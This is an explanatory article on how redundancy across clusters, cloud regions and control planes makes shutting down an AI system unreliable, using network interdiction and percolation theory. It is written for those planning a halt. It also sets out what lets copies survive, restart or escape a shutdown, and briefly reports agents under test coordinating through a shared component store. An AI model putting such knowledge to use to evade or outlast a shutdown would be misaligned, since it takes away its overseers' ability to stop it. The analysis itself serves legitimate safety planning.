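# How redundancy in distributed computing limits the reliability of shutting down an AI system

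## What it takes to stop an AI system that runs in many places

Shutting down an AI system means ending the computation that produces its outputs. On one computer, that means closing the program or cutting the power. Operators of large AI services run many copies of the same model on machines in several cities or countries, connected by networks that send traffic around a failure. Engineers build in this redundancy for reliability, but it also means that whoever needs to stop the whole service must stop every part that could carry on alone. Axios wrote in September 2026 that there is "no single plug to pull" (*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). Anyone planning a shutdown therefore needs to know how many parts could carry on alone and who can reach them.

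### Weights, copies and clusters

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its model Kimi K3 online for anyone to download. The file contains 2.8 trillion numbers at about four bits each, or roughly 1.5 terabytes, which fits easily on a single hard disk. Running the model takes far more equipment. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of the model-serving program vLLM, the whole model barely fits into one NVIDIA server with eight B300 chips, or needs at least sixteen of the older B200 chips. Anyone trying to stop such a model therefore has to deal with both a file that can sit unnoticed on a disk anywhere and a running process that needs expensive machines and a good deal of electricity.

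A copy is one complete running instance of a model that can work without the others. A cluster is a group of machines in one place that together run one or more copies. When a copy spans several machines, the serving software links them at start-up, so if one machine fails, the rest stay on but can't answer requests (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow*). Restoring the copy can take up to ten minutes, because a machine has to restart and load the weights from remote storage. If a service had only one copy, a single failed machine could stop it for that long.

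Services have other copies, though, and a load balancer (the software that shares out incoming requests) sends new work to whichever ones still run. KevlarFlow, a system built by Qian and colleagues, also repairs a broken copy with a machine from a neighboring one, and it stores the state of half-finished answers on other machines so that work in progress continues there. In their tests, recovery time fell from ten minutes to about 30 seconds. They used a small model on at most sixteen rented machines, so the result may not hold for a model the size of Kimi K3. Still, the engineering is clearly moving toward faster recovery, and the faster a service recovers, the sooner a stop ends unless someone takes further action.

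### Why services survive the loss of a part

Cloud companies, which rent out computers in their own data centers, pursue the same aim on a larger scale. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains to its customers that if all their machines are in one location and that location fails, none of the machines will be available.

Cloud companies limit the damage from local failures by physically separating their data centers. They group nearby data centers into regions, each built to fail separately from the others. AWS (2024) describes each of its regions as three or more "availability zones", each made up of one or more data centers with their own power and network connections. The zones of a region lie up to 100 kilometers apart, so that one fire, flood or power cut should not reach two of them. AWS also staggers its software updates between zones. According to AWS's *Resilience in Amazon Virtual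 Private Cloud*, customers can run applications that fail over between zones without interruption, meaning that work moves automatically from a failed machine or site to a working one. Failover software ordinarily cannot detect why a site has stopped responding, so a deliberate stop triggers the same transfer as a flood.

AI services now spread their work across regions too. *GORGO* (Toniolo, Thorstenson and Dinesh, 2026) describes a growing practice of sending users' requests through a proxy to copies around the world. *HACO* (2026), a paper on making AI agents more reliable, documents how the big cloud platforms sell processing across regions. Under Microsoft's "global" setting, any of its regions that has the model may process a request. Google's global endpoint does not show the developer which region processed a request. A customer who discovered a problem with its own use of a model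 might therefore have to ask the cloud company where the computation took place.

The control plane is the software that decides what runs where. It starts and deletes machines and changes their settings, while the machines that do the work form the data plane. Control planes are complicated and fail more often than data planes, so AWS separates the two and builds its data planes to keep working without them. Once started, a rented machine does not need the control plane to stay running or to start again after a reboot. A working control plane is probably the quickest way to stop a system, since its commands reach machines in many places without anyone having to visit them. If it fails or cannot be reached, the machines stay on and operators lose the orderly way to turn them off.

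### Isolating, halting and keeping halted

The word "shutdown" can refer to three different goals. Isolating a system means cutting its connections to the outside, which may leave it running. Halting it means stopping the computation. Keeping it halted means preventing regrowth, in which stopped copies restart automatically or new copies are started elsewhere.

In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026), Hall writes that when a company controls the servers running a model, cutting their power or network connection may be enough. That may often be true, but the two actions have different effects. Cutting the network connection prevents a copy from receiving requests or sending results, but the copy can still continue any work in its memory. It can also communicate again once someone restores the link, or through a second link that nobody knew about. Cutting the power stops all computation,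 but the machines may start up again when the power returns, and by then the control plane may have launched a replacement in another city.

How thorough a stop must be depends on the danger. Complete isolation is enough to end a stream of fraudulent messages, but it is less adequate when nobody can be sure of having found every connection, or when the concern is that the system will resume later. Halting the system without any measure against regrowth leaves open the chance that it could return, just as incomplete isolation leaves connections through which it can still act.

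### Six sites where a halt is possible

The problem is hardest with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks largely on their own by using tools such as email, databases and payment services. An agent has two main parts, which often run on different companies' servers. The model produces text, including requests to use a tool, and a separate, conventional program carries those requests out. As the legal scholar Oren Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and the program that holds the account sends the email. Perez, who also studied some 1,400 reported AI incidents and forty laws and policies, identifies six places where someone can halt such a system, none of which is sufficient alone.

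| Site | What a halt there does | What may carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends new output | Instructions already issued | Model provider |
| The tool interfaces | Cuts the program off from a tool or service | The program, which may retry or find another tool or route | Company deploying the agent |
| The server running the agent's program | Ends the program on that server | The model, for everyone else who uses it; the program, if it starts again elsewhere | Deploying company or cloud operator |
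| The servers running the model | Ends answers to the program's requests | The program, with tool calls already under way | Model provider |
| The hardware | Withholds the processors | Chips already in someone's hands, since export controls cover buying them and not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Turns off the equipment on that supply | Effects the agent has already had elsewhere; the cut may also damage the logs | Utility or data center |

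Perez does not regard the six places to intervene as exhaustive. He added a further one, the channel between agents, after OpenAI agents under test coordinated through a shared store of software components in July 2026. Anthropic withdrew its model Claude Fable 5 from all users in June 2026, which shows that a provider can end access to a model and still be able to redeploy it later.

An agent that pays a company's suppliers might run on a server the company rents, call a model that another firm operates, and hold a login for the company's bank. Suppose it starts paying forged invoices, and the model provider notices first and stops answering its requests. The agent can no longer use that model to plan, but its program is still running and will continue with a second model if its developers gave it one as a fallback. The forty payment orders that have already reached the bank still go through.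 If the company had shut down the server instead, the agent would have sent no further orders, but the model would have kept serving its other users, and only the bank could have stopped the forty payments.

The second model in this story is plausible. *HACO* describes a system that sends each step of an agent's work to one or more models, in one or more places, and learns from the results which to prefer. The researchers were trying to keep agents working, and they succeeded in a trial on Microsoft's cloud. When they made an endpoint labeled as American fail, the system moved requests to endpoints labeled as Japanese and Swedish.

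*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, states that stopping one instance stops the wider activity only if the remaining components depend on it or someone can interrupt them too. Reliability engineers spend much of their effort removing that kind of dependence. The analysis argues that distribution does not in itself make a system uncontrollable, because boundaries between parts and coordinated authorization can preserve the ability to intervene. However, someone has to build in these features beforehand.

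### Who will act, and whether anyone knows where the copies are

A single party rarely controls all six sites. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis from a policy research center at Georgetown University, that the party with technical control over a switch may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Somebody has to work out where the incident comes from, which switch would end it with the least disruption, who owns that switch, how to reach them, and how to check afterwards that it worked. The answers vary so much by case that three situations need separate treatment.

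The easiest case is one in which the company running the model wants to stop it and has the passwords, the inventory of machines and access to the control plane. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial" at a local level. The remaining obstacles are faults in the company's own arrangements, such as a copy missing from the inventory or an automatic restart that nobody disabled.

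An operator may be unable to stop its AI system because it has lost control of its own accounts, or it may refuse because it disputes the order to stop. If others know where the hardware is, the work then falls to cloud companies, data-center owners and electricity suppliers, each of which can turn off only its own part. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge that shutting down AI systems contained to data centers is relatively straightforward technically. Their judgment is not based on a trial, and it does not cover the task of getting several companies in several countries to switch off within the same hour. Perez found no law or policy that provides for a halt at several sites at once.

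An AI system is hardest to stop when copies run on unknown hardware, for instance because someone stole the weights or the developer published them. Investigators first have to find the copies. In the most hopeful scenario that Barnett and colleagues describe, the system has reached only a few data centers, and investigators trace it by its internet addresses. They can then deal with it as they would a system on known hardware. In the least hopeful scenario, many copies run on personal computers or on a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. The three researchers think that tracking down such a system could be "effectively impossible", and they are unsure whether shutting it down is technically feasible at all. Vermeer told Hall that stopping a system on a global scale was "an almost impossible thing to do".

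How hard it is to stop a system that runs in many places depends heavily on the size of the model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that publishing weights does not by itself spread the capability widely, because running a model at scale still takes specialized hardware, typically in central clusters and at a cost beyond most actors. That hardware remains a place to intervene. The large number of chips Kimi K3 needs supports the argument. Small models weaken it. Qian and colleagues ran each copy of their eight-billion-parameter model on four machines, each with one 24-gigabyte graphics card. The argument would also fail for large models if peer-to-peer operation became practical, with many participants' machines jointly running one model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* predicts that this arrangement would leave no obvious point of intervention.

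A model can be in more than one of these situations at once. The developer of a downloadable model may shut down its own service within minutes while copies that other people downloaded keep running.

### A running example with 18 clusters

Different ways of stopping an AI system can be compared by applying each to the same simple, hypothetical system. In this example, three cloud companies serve one model. Each company uses two regions with three clusters per region, for a total of 18 clusters. Every cluster holds a complete copy of the model, including its weights, and can work without the other 17.

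A user's request arrives at one of two routers. Either router can pass it to any of six gateways, one for each region, and the gateway sends it to one of three clusters in that region. If a cluster fails, its gateway uses the other two. If a whole region fails, the routers send its traffic to the remaining regions, and if one router fails, the other takes over. A separate credential service handles no requests but issues the digital keys without which clusters are not supposed to answer them. The model's operator runs the routers and the credential service, while the cloud companies own the machines in the regions and can turn them off.

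Real services have similar layouts. Anthropic (2026) offers its Claude models on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, runs them on three different kinds of chip, and lists greater resilience for customers as one of the benefits. The routers in the layout do the same job as the proxies that Toniolo and colleagues describe, and the three clusters per region match AWS's stated minimum of three zones. A real service would be larger and less regular, and outsiders would seldom know its full layout.

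Removing routers and gateways can isolate the copies but doesn't halt them, because routers and gateways only carry traffic. A halt has to take effect in the clusters, where the computation runs. Whether the credential service can be used to isolate or halt the copies depends on how long a permission lasts and what a cluster does when it expires. The example doesn't specify either of these, or whether anything restarts a stopped cluster.

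## Counting cuts when the whole layout is known

Much of the mathematics of cuts comes from a Cold War study of railways. In *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities*, written for the US Air Force, Harris and Ross (1955) estimated how much freight the Soviet Union could send by rail into Eastern Europe and found the bottleneck that set the limit. Their method suits any network with a complete map, such as the running example with its 18 clusters.

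Harris and Ross drew the railways as a diagram of points and links. Each point stood for a railway division, a district that dispatched trains locally, and each link had a capacity in tons per day. The diagram had 44 points and 105 links, according to Schrijver's *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (2012). It could carry at most 163,000 tons of freight a day. A line of links across the map, labeled "the bottleneck", had capacities that also added up to 163,000 tons. All the freight had to cross that line, so no timetable could have moved more. The best traffic pattern used only about 58 percent of the capacity in western Russia, so bombing a railway line there might have made no difference to the total. Schrijver points out that Harris and Ross computed the maximum flow in order to find the cut.

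Specialists of the time usually judged a railway by its main through lines. Harris and Ross objected that trains might still get through on other track even if an air force cut all of those lines. In one example, a direct line between two towns carries 30 trains a day and a detour carries 10. Harris and Ross guessed that the detour would carry 15 to 18 after a cut on the direct line, because the terminals at both ends could already handle 40. The usual load on a backup route can be a poor estimate of what it will carry in an emergency, and the same is probably true of a data center that takes over work from a neighboring one.

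### Why counting routes gives the number of cuts

Harris put the general problem to two colleagues at RAND. In 1956 Ford and Fulkerson, in *Maximal Flow Through a Network*, published the answer, which mathematicians now call the max-flow min-cut theorem. It concerns goods that travel from a source to a destination over links of limited capacity. A cut, in this setting, is a set of links that blocks every route. The theorem states that the largest possible flow equals the total capacity of the smallest cut:

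$$\text{largest flow} = \min_{D} \sum_{k \in D} u_k$$

where *D* stands for any cut and *u<sub>k</sub>* for the capacity of link *k*.

The flow can never exceed the capacity of any cut, because everything that reaches the destination has to cross every cut. It is harder to show that some cut exactly matches the largest flow. Ford and Fulkerson looked at the links that are full in every largest flow. Suppose those links left a route open. Each link on that route would then have spare room in at least one largest flow. Averaging these flows would give another largest flow with spare room along the entire route, so more goods could go that way, which contradicts the flow being the largest. The links that are always full must therefore block every route. Ford and Fulkerson showed how to pick from them a set that each shipment crosses exactly once, so the capacity of that set equals the flow.

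The number on each link can represent the effort needed to cut it instead of its capacity. The smallest cut is then the one that completely separates the source from the destination with the least total effort. Computers can find it quickly even in large networks.

Karl Menger proved in 1927 that, for two points with no direct link between them, the fewest intermediate points whose removal separates the two equals the largest number of routes that share no intermediate point. The same holds for removing links, if the routes counted are those that share no link. Suppose there are at most six routes that share no intermediate point. Separating the two points takes at least six removals, because each route must lose a different point. The max-flow min-cut theorem shows that six are enough. To apply it, we split each intermediate point into an entrance and an exit joined by a link of capacity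 one, and give all other links unlimited capacity. Removing a point then means cutting its inner link, so the largest flow equals the number of separate routes and the smallest cut equals the fewest removals.

Menger's theorem lets a planner check that a count is the minimum. If six removals cut every route, and there are six separate routes, then six is the minimum. The count also depends on whether the planner removes machines or links. Removing a machine removes all of its links, so removing machines never takes more cuts than removing links and often takes far fewer.

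Counting routes can underestimate the cuts needed when each source has to reach its own destination. Ford and Fulkerson give a small network of this kind in which the largest flow is 3 but the smallest cut has a value of 4. The theorem applies to an AI service if any copy may answer any user, because one can then treat all the users as a single source and all the copies as a single destination. If some customers' requests have to stay in particular regions, there can be fewer routes than necessary cuts, and a planner who relies on the number of routes may prepare too few cuts.

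### Two cuts, six or eighteen

In the running example, users reach the clusters through two routers, so removing both isolates all 18 clusters in two cuts. Removing any single machine is not enough, because the route through router A and gateway 1 shares no machine with the route through router B and gateway 2. Cutting the cables between routers and gateways instead would take 12 cuts, since each router links to each of the six gateways.

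Suppose the gateways are also permitted to connect the clusters directly to the outside, for instance to fetch data or call a tool. Removing the routers no longer helps, and isolation takes six cuts instead of two because each gateway is a separate route out.

Halting the system takes 18 cuts, one for each cluster, because any cluster left on can work alone.

Reliability engineers call a set of parts a minimal cut set if losing all of them stops the system but losing only some of them does not. A minimal cut set can be much larger than the minimum cut. If the routers are the only way in, the example has 65 minimal cut sets that separate the users from the clusters. One consists of the two routers. The other 64 contain no routers, so each must include either the gateway or all three clusters in every region. Two options in each of six regions give 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 sets, with between 6 and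 18 machines in each. For a halt, the only minimal cut set is all 18 clusters.

A model is easier to halt when it runs in stages, with each machine holding one part of the model and passing its results to a machine that holds the next part. Suppose 18 machines share the work, with six on stage one, five on stage two, four on stage three and three on stage four, and any machine can work with any machine in the next stage. Answers stop once any stage has no machines left, so cutting the three machines on stage four is enough. The other 15 machines are still on, however, and one replacement machine for stage four would restore the service.

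Sharing machines between copies makes a service much more likely to survive accidents without making it harder to stop on purpose. Suppose a service runs three copies, each on four machines, with one machine per stage. If the copies cannot share, a copy stops when it loses any of its machines, so 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 different sets of three machines will stop all three copies. If a broken copy can borrow a machine from a neighbor, as in the KevlarFlow system that Qian and colleagues built, only four sets of three will stop the service, each made up of the three machines that hold the same stage. An accident that disables three of the 12 machines at random stops the service 29 percent of the time without sharing and about 2 percent of the time with it. Someone who knows which machine holds which stage needs three cuts in either case.

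### Choosing cuts on a limited budget

Someone who can't cut everything has to choose. The operations researcher Kevin Wood set out the standard model of this choice in *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993), and Royset and Wood (2007), in *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem*, restate it. An interdictor removes links within a budget, and the network's user then sends as much as possible through whatever is left. Mathematicians call this two-level, or bilevel, optimization. As *Randomized Max-Vertex-Coverage Interdiction under Matroid Constraints* (2026) describes it, a leader decides first and a follower then reacts in the best way available. In symbols, the interdictor looks for

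$$z(R) = \min_{x}\; \max_{y}\; \text{flow}(y) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_k r_k x_k \le R, \qquad 0 \le y_k \le u_k(1-x_k)$$

Here *x<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the interdictor cuts link *k* and 0 otherwise, *r<sub>k</sub>* is the amount of resource that cut requires, *R* is the total resource available, *u<sub>k</sub>* is the link's capacity and *y<sub>k</sub>* is the flow the user sends over it. The flow into each intermediate point must equal the flow out. The result *z(R)* is the flow that remains after the best possible attack.

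This model already accounts for rerouting, because the user plans the flow after seeing the cuts. Failover software in a cloud service does much the same thing.

If the six regions of the running example have capacities of 40, 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 units, and one cut switches off a whole region, the best way to use a limited number of cuts is to start with the largest regions.

| Regions switched off | Units left | Share of the original 140 |
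|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 100% |
| 1 | 100 | 71% |
| 2 | 60 | 43% |
| 3 | 40 | 29% |
| 4 | 20 | 14% |
| 5 | 10 | 7% |
| 6 | 0 | 0% |

*Robust Network Enhancement* (2026) notes that interdiction studies either fix a budget and look for the most disruption or fix a target and look for the lowest cost. A planner can read the table both ways. Two cuts throttle the system by removing 80 of its 100 units of capacity, but halting it takes four, because removing the last 20 units takes two more.

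Whether throttling helps depends on how much capacity the system needs to do harm. *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction* (2026) models such a need as a supply requirement that the defender must meet after the attacker has removed some points and destroyed some links. If a flood of fraudulent messages needs at least 50 units to be worth running, three cuts end it. If a single working cluster is already dangerous, capacity must fall to zero, and the easy early cuts only delay the harm.

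Returns do not always shrink in this way. If either router can carry all the traffic, removing one leaves the full 140 units, and removing both leaves users with nothing. An interdictor with a budget of one should therefore ignore the routers, but one with a budget of two should attack both, provided that isolation is enough. Royset and Wood found similar irregularities when they plotted surviving flow against total cost for a test grid. *Supermodularity and Submodularity in Network Interdiction* (2026) gives conditions under which one attack makes the next more or less valuable, and uses them to solve such problems about ten times faster. In some of its cases, the defender can also repair or reinforce the network.

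### How hard it is to find the best cuts

Cutting off all flow with the fewest resources is a minimum-cut problem. Reducing flow as far as possible with limited resources is much harder, because they may be enough to remove only some of the links in any cut. Royset and Wood show that the interdictor must choose a cut and then choose which of its links to remove to minimize the remaining capacity. The second step is manageable, but a large network can contain an enormous number of cuts to try.

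The problem is "strongly NP-complete", which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every network, even when all the costs and capacities are small numbers. It remains this hard when every link has the same cost. *Extensions to Network Flow Interdiction on Planar Graphs* (2008) describes a somewhat easier case, in which the network has a single source and destination and can be drawn without crossing lines. A known method is fast on these networks as long as the numbers involved are small. Data networks with many backup links generally don't have that shape.

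Even finding an approximately optimal set of cuts is hard. Chestnut and Zenklusen (2015), in *Hardness and Approximation for Network Flow Interdiction*, gave the first method with a guarantee: the surviving flow is at most 2(*n* − 1) times the minimum achievable, where *n* is the number of points. The running example has 28 points, counting the users and a common destination, so the guarantee would be a factor of 54, which is too loose for planning a shutdown.

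These results describe the worst case. In practice, the mathematics is unlikely to be the obstacle to shutting down a service whose operator has a full inventory. Royset and Wood computed the complete trade-off between cost and surviving flow for a road network covering Maryland, Virginia and Washington, with 3,672 points and about 10,000 links. Their method came within 1 percent of the best answer in less than nine seconds on a laptop of the time. The running example has only 26 machines, and a computer can try all 230,230 ways of removing six of them.

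The order of moves also affects the difficulty. In *Stronger Hardness for Maximum Robust Flow and Randomized Network Interdiction*, Matuschke (2025) studied a game in which the user commits to routes first and loses whatever was traveling over any link the interdictor then removes. He proved that finding the user's best plan is NP-hard even when the interdictor can remove only two links, which settled an open question. In Wood's version, where the user reroutes after the cuts, the problem can be solved for any fixed number of cuts by trying all the combinations. A service with automatic failover resembles Wood's version, so the best cuts should be easier to find, but rerouting also keeps more of the service running after each cut.

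### The chance that every cut works

The counts so far assume that every cut works. Real cuts sometimes fail because a machine doesn't respond to a command, a technician pulls the wrong cable, or a password is out of date. If each of *n* cuts works independently with probability *p*, then all of them work with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. With *p* = 0.99, the two routers both go down 98 percent of the time, six cuts all work 94 percent of the time, and 18 cuts all work 83 percent of the time. Using this method on 18 clusters therefore leaves at least one running about one time in six.

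Redundancy keeps the service running as long as any one cluster works, so a shutdown has to stop every cluster. To halt all 18 with 99 percent reliability, each cut has to work 99.94 percent of the time, which means failing no more than about once in 1,800 attempts. Few organizations will have tested their stopping procedures often enough to know whether they meet that standard.

Average surviving capacity can hide the risk that a complete copy of the system survives. *Stochastic Network Interdiction* (Cormican, Morton and Wood, 1998) extended Wood's model to attacks that succeed only some of the time, with an interdictor who minimizes the expected surviving flow. For 18 equal clusters and cuts that work 99 percent of the time, the expected surviving capacity is 1 percent of the original. That is an excellent result for intercepting drug shipments, one of the paper's intended uses, but it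 describes a shutdown poorly, because a shutdown usually leaves nothing running and occasionally leaves a complete working copy.

Retrying helps a lot if the failures are accidental. In more than nine out of ten failed shutdowns of this kind, exactly one cluster is still on. If a second attempt on each surviving cluster also works 99 percent of the time, the chance of a complete halt rises from 83 to 99.8 percent. This requires someone to check which clusters have stopped, and it only works if the cause of the failure has gone away. A second attempt with the same wrong password, for example, would also fail.

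### When the cuts share a weak point

The cuts in a real shutdown are seldom independent. An operator would probably send all 18 commands through the same control plane, from the same account, over the same network. A fault in any of these could block every command at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. This dependence changes both the odds that the shutdown succeeds and the way it can fail.

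Two systems can differ in where faults occur even if any given cluster in either one ignores its stop command 1 percent of the time. If the clusters fail independently, all 18 stop with probability 0.83. If every fault lies in a shared channel, and the clusters always obey a command that gets through, all 18 stop with probability 0.99. But a failure of the shared channel leaves all 18 running, whereas independent failures typically leave only one. A planner who needs a complete halt may therefore prefer the shared channel, while one who mainly wants to stop at least some clusters may prefer independent faults.

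Most real arrangements lie somewhere in between. If the channel works with probability *c* and each cluster then obeys with probability *p*, the whole shutdown succeeds with probability

$$c \times p^{18}$$

With *c* and *p* both at 0.995, this comes to 0.91. Improving the clusters can't raise the total above *c*. Beyond a certain point, the channel becomes the limit, and money spent on making individual machines shut down more reliably is wasted.

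The obvious remedy is a second channel, such as a phone line to staff in each data center who can cut the power by hand. If each channel fails 1 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons, both fail only once in 10,000 attempts. But if one in ten of each channel's failures comes from something they share, such as a staff directory that lists the wrong contacts or a common login system, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000. That is still far better than the 100 in 10,000 for a single channel, but about eleven times the risk with unrelated channels.

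Common causes can also help the stopper. When engineers remove a shared dependency to make a service more reliable, they also remove a place where a single cut would be enough. Deliberately keeping a shared dependency, such as the credential service in the running example, could reduce the number of cuts needed from 18 to one, if the clusters stop without it.

### Missing copies and repaired links

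All of these counts assume that the map is complete. Even 18 perfect cuts would leave an unlisted nineteenth cluster running. If there is a 5 percent chance that the inventory has missed a copy, no shutdown based on it can be more than 95 percent reliable. With cuts that each work 99 percent of the time, reliability in the running example drops from 83 to 79 percent. Harris and Ross raised the same concern about railways, writing that success depends largely on how complete, accurate and timely the commander's information is, and that the commander needs it while the attacks are going on.

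Some recent work does not assume a single known map. *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics* (2026) simulates many plausible versions of a smuggling network and looks for cuts that do well across all of them. This is a sensible way to reduce traffic, but it helps less with a halt, where a good average is not enough. If investigators know only that the 18 clusters are in separate data centers among a group of 25, they have to switch off all 25. For networks of many thousands of machines, there may not even be a list of possible locations. Researchers instead study what share of the machines must be removed before the network breaks into disconnected pieces, which is the subject of percolation theory.

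The counts also assume that whatever someone cuts stays cut. Harris and Ross listed what a railway needs to recover, including spare materials, repair crews and land for a bypass. *Efficiently Interdicting a Time-Expanded Transshipment Network* (Derbes, 1997) models interdiction over successive time periods, so a link can be missing for a while and then come back. An AI system's equivalent of a repair crew is software that restarts stopped copies, which may need only minutes. If a team takes an hour to work through all 18 clusters and each comes back after 30 minutes, the system will never be completely off, even if the team makes every cut correctly.

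## Removing machines from large networks that are only partly mapped

When thousands of machines belong to many different owners, a planner may have only a partial list of them and a rough idea of how many connections each one has. The planner can still use percolation theory, a branch of statistical physics, to estimate how many machines must be removed to break up the network.

### The point at which a network breaks up

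A machine's degree is the number of other machines it links to directly. In a well-connected network, most machines belong to a single connected piece called the giant component, which contains a sizeable share of the whole however large the network is. Removing machines shrinks the giant component until, at the percolation threshold, it breaks into many fragments, each tiny compared with the original network.

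To see where the threshold lies, imagine exploring the network by following a link to a machine and then moving on through its other links. The exploration can go on indefinitely only if each machine offers, on average, at least one onward link. Counting the link used to arrive, a machine reached in this way needs an average degree of at least two. Network scientists call this the Molloy-Reed condition, after the two mathematicians who first derived it. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, reached it by another route and wrote it as

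$$\kappa = \frac{\langle k^2 \rangle}{\langle k \rangle} \ge 2$$

where ⟨*k*⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨*k*²⟩ is the mean of the squared degrees. The ratio κ is the average degree of a machine at the end of a randomly chosen link. It is higher than the ordinary mean because well-connected machines sit at the end of more links. Suppose half the machines have one link and half have seven. The mean degree is 4, but seven out of eight link ends belong to the well-connected half, so κ is 6.25.

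Now suppose someone removes a fraction *f* of the machines at random. A machine at the end of a link used to have κ − 1 onward links on average, and a share 1 − *f* of those still lead to a working machine. The network breaks up when (κ − 1)(1 − *f*) falls to one, which gives

$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{\kappa - 1}$$

In a random network, where every pair of machines is equally likely to have a link, κ equals the mean degree plus one. With a mean degree of 4, κ is 5 and *f* is 0.75, so a random network of 10,000 machines breaks up after 7,500 random removals, with the other 2,500 machines still running. Uneven degrees make a network more robust to random removal. The network in which half the machines have one link and half have seven also has a mean degree of 4, but it breaks up only after 81 percent of its machines are removed.

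The formula uses only two averages, which a planner can estimate from a sample of machines. It assumes that links are random apart from the number each machine has, and that short loops are rare. The result is only a rough guide in networks where a machine's neighbors are often linked to each other.

### Random and targeted removal

The idea of a sharp breaking point is older than this formula. In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) studied how several hundred military communication stations could stay in touch after an enemy attack. He simulated a grid of 324 stations and destroyed stations with varying probability. A grid with about three times the minimum number of links survived very heavy attacks, losing almost nothing beyond the destroyed stations, and adding more links helped little. Each grid held up as the attack grew, then deteriorated rapidly past a certain point. Links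 that were down half the time did little harm as long as all the stations worked. Baran concluded that designers could force an enemy to destroy "n of n stations", and anyone who has to stop such a network faces the same difficulty.

Baran's grid had no especially important stations, but many real networks do. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compares two generated networks with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links each. One was random, so its nodes had similar numbers of links. The other was scale-free, meaning that most nodes had only a few links while a small number of hubs had very many. Removing 5 percent of the scale-free network's nodes at random left the average path length between the others unchanged, but removing the 5 percent with the most links doubled it. In the random network, it made little difference which nodes were removed.

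"Error and attack tolerance of complex networks" reports the same contrast in real data. A map of 6,209 of the separately run networks that make up the internet broke up when about 3 percent of them, the most connected, were removed. For a sample of 325,729 web pages, the figure was 6.7 percent. The paper also reports that its random network broke up after losing 28 percent of its nodes, but the formula gives 75 percent for a mean degree of 4. The formula is the safer guide because it reproduces a result that mathematicians had already proved for random networks.

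The formula also explains why hubs protect against random failures. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with degree *k* falls roughly as *k*<sup>−α</sup>. Cohen and colleagues showed that when α is 3 or less, κ keeps growing with the size of the network, so the threshold approaches 100 percent. They took α to be about 2.5 for the internet. At that value, a network of a million nodes has a κ of about 100, so someone removing nodes at random would have to remove about 99 percent of them.

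A year later, the same group analyzed targeted removal in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (2001). Removing hubs lowers κ directly and also takes links away from the remaining nodes. When α is 2.5, the most connected 1 percent of nodes have about 22 percent of all link ends. Solving the group's equation for a network whose least connected nodes have one link shows that the network breaks when about 5.6 percent of nodes have been removed, which includes every node with more than about seven links. Shortly before the break, routes between the remaining nodes become very long, so a system that depends on fast communication may fail earlier.

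Callaway, Newman and colleagues (2000), in *Network robustness and fragility*, found exact solutions for networks with any mix of degrees. In a network with α at 2.5 and a limit on the size of its hubs, more than 80 percent of the nodes can fail at random before the giant component disappears. With α at 2.7 and hubs removed first, removing about 1 percent is enough. Researchers had disagreed over whether such networks were fragile, because only a few nodes had to be removed, or robust, because the giant component survived until every node above quite a low degree was removed. Callaway and colleagues showed that both descriptions fit the same data. In their example, the 1 percent included every node with more than ten links. In a network of a million machines, removing 1 percent would still mean finding and reaching 10,000 of them.

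### When the map has gaps

Targeted removal works only if the planner knows which machines are the hubs. *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* tested attacks based on incomplete knowledge, using a model of the internet with 6,470 nodes, in which the largest hub had 1,458 links. Overlooking that one hub made the attack much less efficient, and overlooking some of the medium-sized nodes also weakened it. Baran had similarly warned that a physical attack meant to cut a network in two fails if the attacker does not know about every link along the cut.

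A planner with no map can still do better than random removal by picking any known machine and removing one of the machines it links to. In the network where half the machines have one link and half have seven, a machine found by following a link has 6.25 links on average, compared with 4 for a machine chosen at random.

An incomplete list also limits what anyone can achieve, however well they choose which machines to remove. If a list of the random network's 10,000 machines omits 3,000 at random, removing every listed machine leaves those 3,000 with a mean degree of 1.2. That is above the threshold of one, and about 940 of them still form a single connected piece. To break up this network, the list has to cover at least three quarters of the machines, and even that may not be enough if the missing machines include hubs.

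### The smallest set that breaks a network

Removing the best-connected machines first is quick but often wasteful, because hubs tend to link to each other and removing one makes the next less important. Researchers call the search for the smallest set that breaks up a network "network dismantling" or "optimal percolation". Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, scored each node by its own degree and the degrees of nodes a few steps away:

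$$\text{CI}(i) = (k_i - 1) \sum_{j} (k_j - 1)$$

Here *k<sub>i</sub>* is the degree of node *i*, and the sum covers all nodes *j* at a chosen distance from it. At a distance of one step, a node with only three links, each to a hub with 50 links, scores 2 × 3 × 49 = 294. A node with ten links, each to a node with two links, scores 9 × 10 × 1 = 90. The method removes the node with the highest score, updates the scores and repeats. Morone and Makse tested it on a network of Twitter users. It broke up the network completely, while removing the same number of users by degree or similar rankings left 30 to 70 percent of the users connected.

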